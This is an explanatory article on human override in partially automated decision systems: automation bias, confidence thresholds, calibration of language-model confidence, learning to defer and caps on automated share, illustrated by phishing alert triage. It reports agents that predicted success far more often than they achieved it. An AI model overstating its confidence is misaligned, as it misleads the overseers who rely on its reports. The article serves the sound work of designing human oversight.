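# Human override and automation bias in partially automated decision systems

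## What is a partially automated decision system?

In a partially automated decision system, software decides some cases alone and passes the rest to people, who usually see the software's recommendation and may overrule it. Organisations use such systems to sort security alerts, renew prescriptions, read mammograms and check the commands that coding agents want to run. They hope the software will handle the routine cases so that people can spend their time on the doubtful ones. Whether this works depends partly on how well the software sorts the cases and partly on how people respond to its recommendations. Much of the research on how people respond concerns automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice instead of checking for oneself, even when other evidence contradicts the advice.

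### One email, three designs

Suppose an employee receives a message, apparently from the payroll department, with a link to a page for confirming bank details. The employee finds it odd and reports it. The message is phishing, an attempt to steal a password by impersonating someone the victim trusts. The report joins the security team's queue, where software examines the message and labels it "harmless" with a confidence score of 70%, which is the software's estimate of how likely its answer is to be right. If the software is well calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches its accuracy, about 70% of the answers it gives at that score are correct.

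In co-pilot mode, the system makes recommendations and a person makes every decision. An analyst opens the report, sees "harmless, 70%" and chooses whether to look further. Inspecting the link, the sender's address and the attachments adds to the handling time, the time a person spends working on a case from opening it to deciding it. An attack that the system wrongly rates as harmless succeeds only if the analyst makes the same mistake.

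In auto-action mode, the system carries out a decision without a person approving it first. The software closes the report as a false alarm, and the message stays in the employee's inbox. This saves analysts time but gives them no chance to catch a mistake.

A mixed system closes some reports and defers others to a person. It can divide them by a confidence threshold, the score at which cases go from human review to automatic action. With a threshold of 95%, the payroll email scores too low and goes to an analyst, who follows the link in a safe environment, finds a counterfeit login page and changes the verdict to "malicious". This is an override, a person's decision to replace or stop what the system recommends or does. If the score had been 97%, the system would have closed the report. An analyst could still have overridden it by reopening the case, but only if someone had looked through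 the closed reports.

A cap is a limit on what the company may automate, whatever the system's confidence. It can apply to a share or number of cases, a type of case, or a stage of the rollout. The company might decide that a person must read every report that mentions payroll. The email would then go to an analyst even if the system's confidence were 97%. Or the company might limit the automated share (the fraction of all cases decided without human review) to one half.

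Microsoft sells a mixed system for this task, the Security Alert Triage Agent. The agent closes the reports it classifies as false alarms and leaves those it classifies as malicious open for an analyst, who can change the classification. Administrators choose which types of alert the agent handles, which caps automation by type. According to Microsoft, more than 90% of user-reported emails are false alarms in most organisations, so an agent that closed all of these and nothing else would have an automated share of over 90%.

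### Counting errors in a small queue

Take a queue of 100 reported emails, of which 12 are malicious. The base rate, meaning the proportion of truly malicious cases in the queue, is then 12%. This is a realistic figure: Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, found about that proportion in a random sample of reports from live operations. Suppose the software labels 15 of the 100 malicious and the other 85 harmless, with these results:

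| | Software's verdict: malicious | Software's verdict: harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly malicious | 9 true positives | 3 false negatives | 12 |
| Truly harmless | 6 false positives | 82 true negatives | 88 |
| Total | 15 | 85 | 100 |

"Positive" here means that the software raised an alarm, and "true" that its verdict was right. (Microsoft's product uses the words differently. It marks a harmless report as a "False Positive" because the alarm in question is the employee's report. In the table the same email is a true negative.)

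Precision is the proportion of alarms that are genuine, here 9 of 15, or 60%. Recall is the proportion of malicious emails that set off an alarm, here 9 of 12, or 75%. The miss rate, the fraction of harmful cases that a reviewer or system lets through, is the remaining 25%. Accuracy is much higher, since 91 of the 100 verdicts are right, but it is a poor guide when the base rate is low. Software that labelled every email harmless would be 88% accurate even though it missed every malicious one.

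Precision also depends on the base rate. If the same software screens 1,000 emails, 12 of them malicious, it still catches 9 but raises false alarms on about 67 harmless emails, so precision drops from 60% to about 12%. The US Federal Aviation Administration's design standard *Automation* (2003) states that when an event is rare, even a very sensitive warning system will inevitably give false alarms, and that users should know to expect them.

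If the software closes the 85 emails it labels harmless and sends the other 15 to an analyst, roughly as Microsoft's agent does, a flawless analyst would clear all six false positives and raise precision to 100%. Recall would stay at 75%, because the three missed attacks are among the emails the software closed. In this design, human review can correct the software's false positives but not its missed attacks.

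### Four outcomes of advice

In co-pilot mode the analyst sees all 100 emails, each with a verdict. The verdict is right in 91 cases and wrong in 9, and the analyst can accept or reject it. That gives four outcomes:

| | Reviewer accepts | Reviewer rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| Advice is wrong | Over-reliance | Appropriate reliance (a correct override) |

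Over-reliance is accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance is rejecting right advice. An analyst over-relies by letting the malicious payroll email through because the software marked it safe. An analyst under-relies by distrusting the software's correct verdict that a newsletter is safe and spending twenty minutes trying to prove it dangerous. When only two verdicts are possible, rejecting the wrong one leaves the right one. When there are more, such as several possible diagnoses, a doctor can rightly reject the machine's answer and still pick a wrong one.

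Some researchers define "appropriate reliance" by more than the accuracy of the final decisions. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and adopted a definition that requires a person to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. Someone who accepts everything from a highly accurate system will usually end up with the right answer, but by this definition is merely complying. The stricter definition suits a partially automated system better, since the reviewer is employed to catch the software's errors.

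### Origins in control rooms and cockpits

These concerns are older than machine learning. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) wrote about operators in process plants where automatic controllers had taken over normal running. Designers who regard the operator as unreliable, Bainbridge observed, still leave that operator the tasks they cannot think how to automate. They also ask the operator to monitor a controller that the company installed because it does the job better. Bainbridge called this an impossible task. If human judgement was not good enough to make the decisions, it is hard to see how it can be good enough to check them. A triage analyst is in a similar position, but can often take several minutes over a case, while a plant may need a response within seconds.

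In the 1990s the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka ran experiments on how people work with automated aids on the flight deck. *Automation Bias*, which they wrote with colleagues, describes the bias as a mental short cut in which people let a prompt from the machine replace "vigilant information seeking and processing". This definition concerns how a person reaches a decision, but later usage is often looser. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, defines the term as the tendency to rely too much on AI systems, which makes it almost a synonym for over-reliance. However, over-reliance is an outcome that anyone can count once the right answer is known, and automation bias is one possible explanation of it.

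The same research distinguished errors of commission, in which a person follows a wrong automated instruction without checking it or despite contrary evidence, from errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) described an error of commission in a flight simulator, where nearly all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire message, although the experimenters had reminded them that five other indicators of fire were available. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

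In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka measured both kinds of error in 80 students on a simplified flight task. The students tracked a moving target with a joystick while responding to 100 events on gauges and a map. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. The aid failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction on six others. Students with the aid knew that it was fallible and that the gauges and map were always right. On average, they missed 2.44 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. Students without the aid hardly ever made either kind of error, missing an average of 0.18 of the same six unannounced events. The aided students still gave more correct responses over the whole session, about 89 compared with the unaided group's 84.

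In phishing triage, whether a missed attack counts as an error of omission or commission depends on the software's design. If the software only highlights suspicious emails, an analyst who passes over an unmarked attack makes an error of omission. If it labels the same email "harmless" and the analyst agrees, the error is one of commission, because the analyst has followed an explicit verdict.

In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley defined four terms that cover distrust of automation as well as excessive trust. Use means voluntarily switching automation on or off. Misuse is over-reliance on it. Disuse is neglect of it, and they traced much of this to false alarms from systems whose designers had ignored the base rate. Abuse is when designers and managers automate a function without regard to the effect on human performance, leaving the operator with whatever tasks remain, which was also Bainbridge's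 complaint.

Engineers usually describe how much a machine does with a ten-level scale that goes back to Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank. In the version that the FAA prints, the system offers no help at level 1. It offers a complete set of options at level 2, narrows them to a few at level 3, and suggests one at level 4. At level 5 it carries out an action if the user approves, and at level 6 it allows a limited time for a veto before acting. At level 7 it acts and then informs the user, at level 8 it informs the user only on request, and at level 9 it informs the user only if it decides to. At level 10 it acts with no human involvement. Co-pilot mode ends at level 5, where the user must approve. Level 6 belongs to auto-action mode because the action goes ahead if nobody responds.

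Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens refined the scale in 2000 by distinguishing four stages of work: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can set a different level of automation for each stage. For example, a triage system might collect all the evidence automatically but leave the verdict to an analyst. For tasks with greater uncertainty and risk, the FAA's standard advises designers to let the system do no more than suggest a preferred option.

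### Why a high approval rate is weak evidence

Managers of a co-pilot system can tell very little from approval rates alone, though a rate above 90% tends to arouse suspicion that reviewers are rubber-stamping its recommendations. Suppose the software is right about 91 of the 100 emails in the queue, and two analysts each approve 91 of its verdicts. The first accepts the 91 right verdicts and overrides the 9 wrong ones, making no mistakes. The second accepts all 9 wrong verdicts and 82 right ones, and overrides the other 9 right ones. That analyst makes 18 mistakes, twice as many as the software would have made alone. Raees and Papangelis make the general point that rates of agreement, and of switching to the machine's answer, don't account for whether the advice was correct. A good reviewer's approval rate should rise as the software improves.

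Counting only the wrong verdicts that a reviewer accepts is a better measure, but it can still mislead because some emails fool both people and software. An analyst who accepts a wrong verdict on one of these emails might have made the same mistake unaided. In Bono's trial, analysts accepted 54% of the software's wrong "malicious" verdicts, while analysts who never saw the software misjudged the same kind of email 48% of the time, a difference well within chance.

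Researchers deal with this in two ways. Some run a control group that works without advice, as Skitka did. Others ask each person for an answer before showing the advice, as in 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed. The second method also allows a more precise measure of over-reliance. The traditional count records over-reliance even if a person's first answer was already wrong and the wrong advice merely agreed with it. Schemmer and colleagues proposed a measure in 2023 that avoids this by considering only cases where either the first answer or the advice was right, but not both.

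A working security team seldom has either kind of comparison. It often does not know which approved verdicts were wrong, since an attack that everyone mistook for a harmless email may never be discovered. The team can insert wrong recommendations on purpose, called planted errors, to see whether reviewers catch them.

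## How does a confidence threshold decide which cases need a person?

Setting a confidence threshold means weighing the expected loss from the software's mistakes against the burden of having a person review cases. C. K. Chow worked out the basic rule in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970) for a recognition system that could "reject" a case, or decline to classify it, for a fixed penalty. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) gives a general form of the rule, in which the system should reject a case whenever the expected loss from answering equals or exceeds that penalty.

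When there are two possible answers, the rule produces two thresholds. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example in which the penalty is 0.2 for rejecting a case and 1 for a wrong answer. The system should answer "positive" when the probability is above 80%, answer "negative" when it is below 20%, and reject everything in between. Probabilities of 88% and 96% lead to the same answer, so the score only has to be accurate enough to put each case on the correct side of the threshold.

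### What a review is worth

In Chow's rule every rejected case costs the same, whatever happens to it next. In an alert queue, a rejected case goes to an analyst, who takes time over it and sometimes misses an attack. Suppose that an alert has probability p of being a real attack, that a missed attack costs L, that a review costs c, and that the reviewer's miss rate is m. Closing the alert automatically costs pL on average. Sending it to the reviewer costs c for certain, plus pmL for the attacks that get past the reviewer as well. Closing is cheaper when pL is less than c + pmL, which rearranges to:

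p < c / (L(1 − m))

A review is expected to prevent a loss of pL(1 − m), and it is worthwhile when that amount exceeds its cost, c. With a perfect reviewer, m is zero and the threshold is c/L, which is Chow's lower threshold.

The formula assigns no cost to harmless alerts that the reviewer wrongly escalates, and it assumes that all missed attacks cost the same and that all attacks are equally hard to spot. The costs are also hard to estimate. According to *Performance measures for classification systems with rejection* (2015), designing a cost function for each problem may not be feasible. However, only the ratio of L to c matters, so a security team only needs to decide how many reviews it would accept to avoid one missed attack.

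Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, use a simpler formula that assumes review is infallible and counts it as a loss only when the alert turns out to be harmless. If a missed attack is ten times as bad as a false alarm, their threshold is 1/11, or about 9%. They add a safety rule that escalates any alert with a probability between 45% and 55%, because they consider those alerts uncertain. The rule has no effect at a 9% threshold, since all of those alerts already go to an analyst. When the losses are this unequal, the alerts that are hard to decide are those near 9%.

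### A queue of 1,000 alerts

Let a review cost 5 and a missed attack 100, in any unit, and let the reviewer miss 17% of attacks. The threshold is 5 / (100 × 0.83), or about 6%. In terms of confidence, the software may close an alert if it is at least 94% sure that the alert is harmless. Now take 1,000 alerts that fall into three groups by risk:

| Risk of attack | Alerts | Attacks among them | Cost if closed | Cost if reviewed |
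|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 700 | 7 | 700 | 3,619 |
| 15% | 200 | 30 | 3,000 | 1,510 |
| 63% | 100 | 63 | 6,300 | 1,571 |
| Total | 1,000 | 100 | 10,000 | 6,700 |

Only the 700 alerts at 1% risk fall below the threshold. Closing them and reviewing the other 300 costs 700 + 1,510 + 1,571, or 3,781, compared with 6,700 for reviewing everything and 10,000 for closing everything. The mixed system lets through about 23 of the 100 attacks, seven that nobody looked at and 16 that the reviewer missed. Reviewing everything would let through 17, so the mixed system's lower cost comes with about six more missed attacks.

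If the reviewer's miss rate is 46% instead, the threshold rises to about 9%, so fewer alerts justify review. Experiments with analysts have produced miss rates of both 17% and 46%. An alert with an 8% risk costs 8 to close, about 6.4 to send to a reviewer who misses 17%, and about 8.7 to send to one who misses 46%. Sending it for review is therefore worthwhile only with the better reviewer.

Taken literally, this means that a company with poor reviewers should automate more. At a miss rate of 95%, the threshold reaches 100% and no alert is worth reviewing. But the company could also reduce its costs by improving review. In this queue, all three groups get the same treatment at either miss rate, yet the weaker reviewer raises the total cost from 3,781 to 6,478. This increase of nearly 2,700 is more than the 1,500 that the company spends on the 300 reviews.

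### Calibration

The software supplies only an estimate of p. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) notes that Chow assumed complete knowledge of the probabilities, and cites work by Fumera and colleagues showing that his rule performs poorly when the estimates contain significant errors.

To measure calibration, an evaluator collects cases with known answers, groups them by confidence, and compares the average confidence in each group with the proportion of right answers. A plot of one against the other is a reliability diagram, on which perfect calibration is a diagonal line. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of cases in each group:

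ECE = Σ (cases in group / all cases) × |accuracy of group − mean confidence of group|

A test of AI agents answering questions about financial documents provides a simple example. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, put 41 questions three times each to models from six companies. When OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol received only the relevant documents, it gave all 123 answers a confidence of 90 or more out of 100, with an average of 98.5. It was right 82.9% of the time. All the answers fall into one group, so the calibration error is simply the difference, 15.6 percentage points. (The true gap may be smaller, since the automatic grader marked some correct answers wrong because of their wording.)

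The Brier score, an alternative that needs no groups, is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. A lower score is better, and a model gets its best expected score by reporting its true estimate. ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) relied mainly on the Brier score in *ConfidenceBench* because ECE depends on how the evaluator draws the groups.

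Good calibration is not enough for sorting cases. In the queue of 1,000 alerts, 100 are attacks, so software that gave every alert a 10% risk would be perfectly calibrated. But it would send every alert to the reviewer, at a cost of 6,700. The saving of 2,919 comes entirely from separating the alerts with a 1% risk from the rest. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, Wang and Zhang (2026) require confidence scores to rank right answers above wrong ones and to match the actual success rates.

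Comparing models by calibration error can also mislead. Suppose two models report 100% confidence in every answer, but one is right 95% of the time and the other 80%. Their calibration errors are 5 and 20 points, yet neither model's confidence helps identify which answers to check. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* that much of the apparent advantage of stronger models arises because higher accuracy lowers calibration error in this way. When they compared models at matched accuracy, the one that had looked better calibrated often came out worse.

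Engineers can correct a miscalibrated score by fitting a curve to past cases with known outcomes. Chowdhury and Tanvir used two standard methods for this. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve, and isotonic regression fits a series of rising steps. Both turn scores into more realistic probabilities, but neither can rank a right answer above a wrong one that originally scored higher.

A correction also may not hold when the cases change. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that, after training for calibration, the expected calibration error was 9.7 points on questions like those in the training data and 18.2 points on other kinds of questions.

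Such a change can be expensive. Suppose attackers learn to imitate the 700 low-risk alerts, and the true risk in that group rises from 1% to 8% while the software's scores stay the same. The software keeps closing these alerts, but they now contain 56 attacks instead of 7. The total cost of the mixed system rises to 8,681, compared with 7,533 for reviewing everything. The company would be better off without automation, but it might not find out, because nobody examines the closed alerts.

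### Where a language model's confidence comes from

A conventional classifier outputs a confidence score with every answer, but a language model produces text, and developers can get a score from it in several ways. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that these methods are not interchangeable, since a model can be well calibrated on one and badly calibrated on another.

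One way to get a confidence score is to average the probabilities that a language model assigns to the tokens, or small units of text, in its answer. Many commercial models do not provide these probabilities. Where they are available, the score depends heavily on the wording of the prompt. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, took answers from five small open models and measured each answer's token probabilities after different prompts. The average score was 0.15 after a bare question and 0.73 after the prompt that had originally produced the answers. Changing the prompt also changed the ranking of the answers. In 8 of 20 combinations of model and question set, it reversed whether token probabilities or the model's own stated confidence was better calibrated.

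Stated confidence is the easiest kind to obtain, because the developer only has to ask the model for a percentage. ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested it on 15 models from 2025 and early 2026 with 200 multiple-choice questions, some of which could be answered correctly only by luck. A model that guessed at random among the four options and always stated 25% would average a Brier score of 0.1875, where lower is better. The best two models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question. Five of the 15 did worse than the random guesser, and the worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367.

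Training may be part of the problem. Developers now train reasoning models by rewarding them for verifiably correct answers, and *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) describes the resulting models as systematically overconfident. On programming tasks, their stated confidence clustered on the same few values for right and wrong answers, and a threshold cannot separate answers with the same score. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) cites earlier work in which such models' stated confidence was usually a worse measure of confidence than their token probabilities.

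The remaining common method is to put the same question to the model many times and count how often the answers agree. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family to graduate-level science questions and competition mathematics. On 77% of the science questions, the largest model gave the same answer at least 80% of the time, and 48% of those answers were wrong. Its majority answer was wrong on 52% of all the science questions, so requiring high agreement hardly reduced the error rate. GPT-4.1 is an old model, but Ding found the same pattern of overconfidence in a smaller check of Claude Opus 4.7.

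Wang and Zhang compared 24 methods of estimating confidence that need no access to a model's internals and found none that was best overall, although methods that combined several signals did well under most conditions. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, sampled 20 answers per question from GPT-5-mini and found that the model's stated confidence, after recalibration, gave a better Brier score than agreement among the answers. On questions about detecting deception, however, every method they tried performed at about chance level in telling right answers from wrong ones.

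Calibration looks worse for agents that carry out long tasks. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, report that some agents that succeeded 22% of the time predicted success with 77% confidence. Asking the agent to look for bugs in its work gave the best calibration. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that an agent's confidence is still useful for ranking cases but needs recalibration before it can be treated as a probability.

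Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, simulated the logs of a large technology company under 26 types of attack and had language models judge the resulting alerts. The system closed an alert if the model called it benign with at least 70% confidence. This removed 90% of the false alarms the models saw, but also 31–44% of the attacks. Even with perfect calibration, a 70% threshold would let the system close alerts with a 30% risk of attack. Under the cost formula, with a reviewer who misses 17% of attacks, closing such an alert makes sense only if a missed attack costs no more than about four reviews. A stricter policy recovered about a third of the lost attacks by requiring 90% confidence and keeping the model from closing alerts that the detection software rated as very risky.

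### Error against automated share

A manager who can't put a monetary value on a missed attack can still see the effect of each threshold by ranking past cases by the system's confidence, highest first, and calculating the error rate among the top 10%, the top 20% and so on. Plotting the error rate among automated cases against the share of cases automated gives what researchers call a risk–coverage curve. If the confidence score is informative, the curve starts low and rises as less certain cases are included, but it is flat if the score is useless.

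For the queue of 1,000 alerts, the curve passes through 1% error at an automated share of 70%, about 4% at a share of 90%, and 10% at 100%. Sánchez's figures for two models, each working with only the relevant documents, give some points from real tests:

| Model | Confidence required | Automated share | Errors among automated answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 90 or more | 79% | 5.2% |
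| Claude Fable 5 | 80 or more | 95% | 10.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | none | 100% | 10.6% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 90 or more | 100% | 17.1% |

A threshold of 90 would halve Fable 5's error rate and send about a fifth of its answers to a person, but it would send none of GPT-5.6-sol's. Although the counts are small (the 5.2% error rate is five wrong answers out of 97), they show why a company cannot reuse one model's threshold for another.

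### Learning to defer

A confidence score does not measure how accurate the person taking over would be. Suppose the software is 60% sure of its verdict on one alert and 90% sure on another. A confidence threshold would defer the first alert before the second. But if analysts are right about only 55% of alerts like the first and 98% of alerts like the second, deferring the second would do more good.

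David Madras and colleagues made this argument in 2018 and proposed "learning to defer", in which the system also learns when the reviewer is likely to be right. Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making*, write out the quantity that the system tries to minimise in training. In slightly simplified notation, it is:

total loss = Σ [(1 − s) × model's loss + s × (reviewer's error + γ)]

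For each case, s is 1 if the system defers to the reviewer and 0 if it decides alone. The reviewer's error is 1 for a wrong decision and 0 for a right one, and γ is a fixed penalty for using the reviewer's time. One neural network learns to classify the cases, and another learns which ones to defer.

Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag extended the method in 2020 to problems with more than two possible answers. They also showed that minimising the loss used by Madras and colleagues does not always produce the best deferral rule, even with unlimited data, and proposed a replacement that does. In *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024) give the best rule when all errors are equally serious and consulting a person carries no penalty. The software decides when it is more likely to be right than any available expert, and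 otherwise the case goes to the expert most likely to be right.

In the cost formula for alerts, this means giving m a different value for each kind of case. Reviewing an alert with a 15% risk costs 5 and normally prevents an expected loss of about 12. If the alert belongs to a type of attack that analysts miss 80% of the time, the review prevents an expected loss of only 3. Sending it to the usual analyst would then cost more than it saves, though a 15% risk might well justify finding an analyst who is better at detecting that type of attack.

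Learning to defer requires data that few organisations have. Leitão and colleagues, who studied fraud detection at the software company Feedzai, point out that the training data must include a human decision on every case, even the easy ones that nobody would normally review. Outcomes can be missing too, since a company that declines a purchase never learns whether it was fraudulent.

The training also causes a problem when the reviewer sees the model's recommendation. Because training doesn't penalize the model's mistakes on cases it defers, the model can become useless on those cases, and the reviewer would then get the worst advice on the hardest cases. Leitão and colleagues suggest training the classifier first and the deferral rule afterwards.

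Alves and colleagues took that approach, with a method that needs only one expert's decision per case and allows for limits on reviewers' time. In simulated fraud detection, it reduced the cost of errors by an average of 8.4% compared with other methods. The nine analysts were synthetic, so the result shows that the method can exploit differences between reviewers, but not how large those differences are in practice.

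Routing questions to real people improved accuracy only slightly in the study by Xu and colleagues, who collected answers from more than 420 members of the public on 1,586 questions. GPT-5-mini alone was right on 68.9% of the test questions. The best routing rule, which used the calibrated confidence of both the model and the humans, was right on 69.3%. The model was wrong and the human majority right on only 8.9% of questions, and confidence scores were poor at identifying those questions. Experts might have done better.

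### A threshold with an error guarantee

An organisation can also choose a threshold without trusting the confidence score, by having experts check what the software would release at each setting. *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (Cho and Sun, November 2026) presents a method for doing this with a statistical guarantee. It applies to systems in which one model writes an answer and another, the verifier, scores it and returns comments for another attempt. The organisation must choose the score an answer needs to go out without review and the number of attempts to allow. Tasks that do not reach that score within the allowed attempts go to a human expert.

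Before deployment, the organisation runs the system on a set of pilot tasks, assigning each at random to one of several candidate thresholds, and experts judge the first answer that meets the threshold. For each combination of threshold and attempt limit, a statistical test gives the probability of seeing so few errors if the true error rate were exactly at the tolerated limit. A combination passes if this probability is small enough. Testing more combinations makes it more likely that a bad one will pass by luck, so the method makes the standard stricter. The organisation adopts the passing combination that automates the most work. If none passes, experts keep all the work.

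The guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the error rate among automatically released answers will be no higher than α. The organisation sets both numbers. With α at 5% and δ at 10%, a single candidate rule would pass if experts evaluated 45 answers and found no errors. With three thresholds and up to ten attempts, 88 evaluations with no errors found are enough for a rule that allows all ten attempts. Each error the experts find raises the number of evaluations required.

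Cho and Sun tested the method on 8,495 questions about financial reports, with GPT-5.4-mini writing the answers and GPT-6-luna verifying them. Correct answers from a public benchmark, with some corrections, stood in for expert judgement. A simple rule that released an answer after five consecutive verifier scores of at least 0.95 automated 77% of the questions, but 5.7% of the released answers were wrong, above the 5% limit. Another that required three consecutive perfect scores kept errors down but automated only 1.3% of the questions.

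With 5,000 evaluations, Cho and Sun's method automated an average of 24% of the questions, with errors in about 1.2% of released answers. With 1,000 evaluations it automated only 2.5%, because no rule passed in 27 of 30 repetitions. If judging an answer takes an expert as long as doing the task, 5,000 evaluations save expert time overall only after about 21,000 further tasks. The number of evaluations needed depends on how far the true error rate lies below the limit. In a simulation, reaching a target of 90% automation took 600 evaluations when the margin was five percentage points and 16,300 when it was one.

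The method does not assume that the verifier's scores are calibrated, but it does assume that the models and their instructions stay the same after the pilot, so an update from the supplier would mean running a new pilot. The pilot tasks must also be independent of one another and come from the same mix as later work, which is hard to ensure when attackers adapt. Finally, the method treats the experts' judgement as the truth, so it does not count errors that the experts share with the software. *Non-Degenerate Risk Certification for Automated Security Decisions* (2026) applies a related idea to network alerts by adding a layer to an existing classifier. The layer either names the attack technique or passes the alert to an analyst.

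An error limit also has to suit the task, because the error rate, like accuracy, is a poor guide when the base rate is low. If the company with 1,000 alerts accepts a 5% error rate among those it closes automatically, it could close all 900 alerts in the 1% and 15% groups, since only 37 of them, or about 4%, are attacks. But those 37 are more than a third of all the attacks in the queue, and the total cost would be 5,271 instead of 3,781.

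### Actions that cannot be undone

Even a well-calibrated confidence score doesn't measure how much a mistake would cost. A coding agent might be 99% sure that a folder is safe to delete. If a backup exists and a mistake would cost 100, the expected loss is 1, so a review that costs 5 isn't worth it. If there is no backup and a mistake would cost 10,000, the expected loss is 100. In that case, with a reviewer who misses 17% of such mistakes, the agent should act alone only if its confidence is at least about 99.94%.

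A figure like that is hard to check. To be 95% sure that the error rate is below 0.06%, an evaluator would need about 5,000 comparable cases without a mistake. Agents like those Kaddour and colleagues tested, which predicted 77% success and achieved 22%, fall far short of that standard. An average error rate is also less reassuring when one error can do lasting damage, because later successes do not restore what the agent deleted.

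Whether an action is reversible depends partly on what happens afterwards. A closed alert can be reopened, but closing it can be final in practice if nobody looks at it again. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) accounts for this in its instructions for a language model that triages alerts. The instructions warn the model that an alert it marks as a false positive "may receive no further human review", while an alert it marks as genuine goes to an analyst. To close an alert, the model must find evidence of a harmless explanation for the activity or show that the alert contains no sign of an attack. An organisation can go further and cap automation by type of case, requiring human approval for every irreversible action whatever the confidence score.

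## What does a cap on the automated share protect against?

A cap limits the harm when the confidence score is wrong about a whole group of cases, because it sends some cases to people whatever the score. It also takes up reviewers' time when the score is right, so an organisation has to decide how much of that time to use for this protection.

### Kinds of cap

A security team that closes alerts automatically could limit itself in several ways:

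| Cap | Example |
|---|---|
| By share | The software may close at most 60% of each day's alerts. |
| By type of case | An analyst must read every alert about a payroll server. |
| By rollout stage | Analysts approve the first 250 closures in advance and check the next 1,000 afterwards. |
| By error budget | Automatic closing stops for the month once audits have found three missed attacks. |
| Automatic fallback | After several signs of trouble in a row, the software must ask for approval again. |

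A cap on the automated share limits how many cases a faulty score can affect, but doesn't account for which cases matter most. A cap by case type suits cases where a mistake would do serious harm, or where a person can get information that isn't available to the software. Rollout stages guard against faults present from the start.

An error budget and a fallback both respond to evidence of trouble. A fallback can act on warning signs before anyone has confirmed an error. For example, the coding agent Claude Code goes back to asking its user after its automatic check has blocked it repeatedly. An error budget works only if someone looks for errors, so a team that never audits its closed alerts will never exceed its budget, however many attacks it misses.

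### A 60% cap on 1,000 alerts

Suppose the queue of 1,000 alerts from the threshold example arrives every day. The software closes the 700 alerts with a 1% risk of attack and sends the other 300 to an analyst. Under a 60% cap it can close only 600, so 100 more low-risk alerts go to the analyst.

Closing those 100 alerts would cost 100 on average, the price of one missed attack. Reviewing them costs 500 in analysts' time plus 17 for the chance that the analyst misses the attack too. The cap therefore costs 417 a day and raises the daily total from 3,781 to 4,198. If the true risk in the low-risk group rises while the scores stay the same, the balance changes:

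| True risk | Cost of closing 100 alerts | Cost of reviewing them | Effect of the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 517 | Costs 417 |
| 6% | 600 | 602 | About even |
| 8% | 800 | 636 | Saves 164 |
| 15% | 1,500 | 755 | Saves 745 |

The break-even point is the same 6% as the threshold.

When 8% of alerts are attacks, the cap's direct saving is small. The software still closes 600 alerts, 48 of which are now attacks, and the day costs 8,517 instead of 8,681. A cap of this size is poor insurance if it only moves 100 alerts to human review. It becomes much more valuable if the team learns from those reviews that the risk has changed.

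The conclusions above are calculated from assumed costs. None of the pilots and experiments described below compared a capped system with the same system using only a threshold.

### Errors on confident cases

When a system sends people only its doubtful cases, their reviews can't reveal its errors on the confident ones. In the alert queue, analysts give verdicts on the 300 riskier alerts but not on the 700 that the system closes.

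Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer*, show how this can make an early mistake permanent. They consider a language model whose accuracy at each confidence level is unknown at first. Experts reveal the right answer only for the questions the system defers. Suppose the model is right 80% of the time at some level, but the first five answers that experts check are all correct, which happens about one time in three. A system that treats this record as the model's true accuracy will start answering alone at that level, and the checks that could have corrected it will stop.

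The proposed remedy is to act on the lowest accuracy that is reasonably consistent with the answers checked so far. A confidence level with no checked answers counts as 0% accurate, so the system defers those questions to experts if they have time. The estimate rises as correct answers accumulate, and once it is high enough, the system starts answering those questions itself, much as in a staged rollout. But the method assumes that accuracy at each level never changes, so it doesn't protect against later drift. Catching drift requires someone to keep checking confident cases indefinitely.

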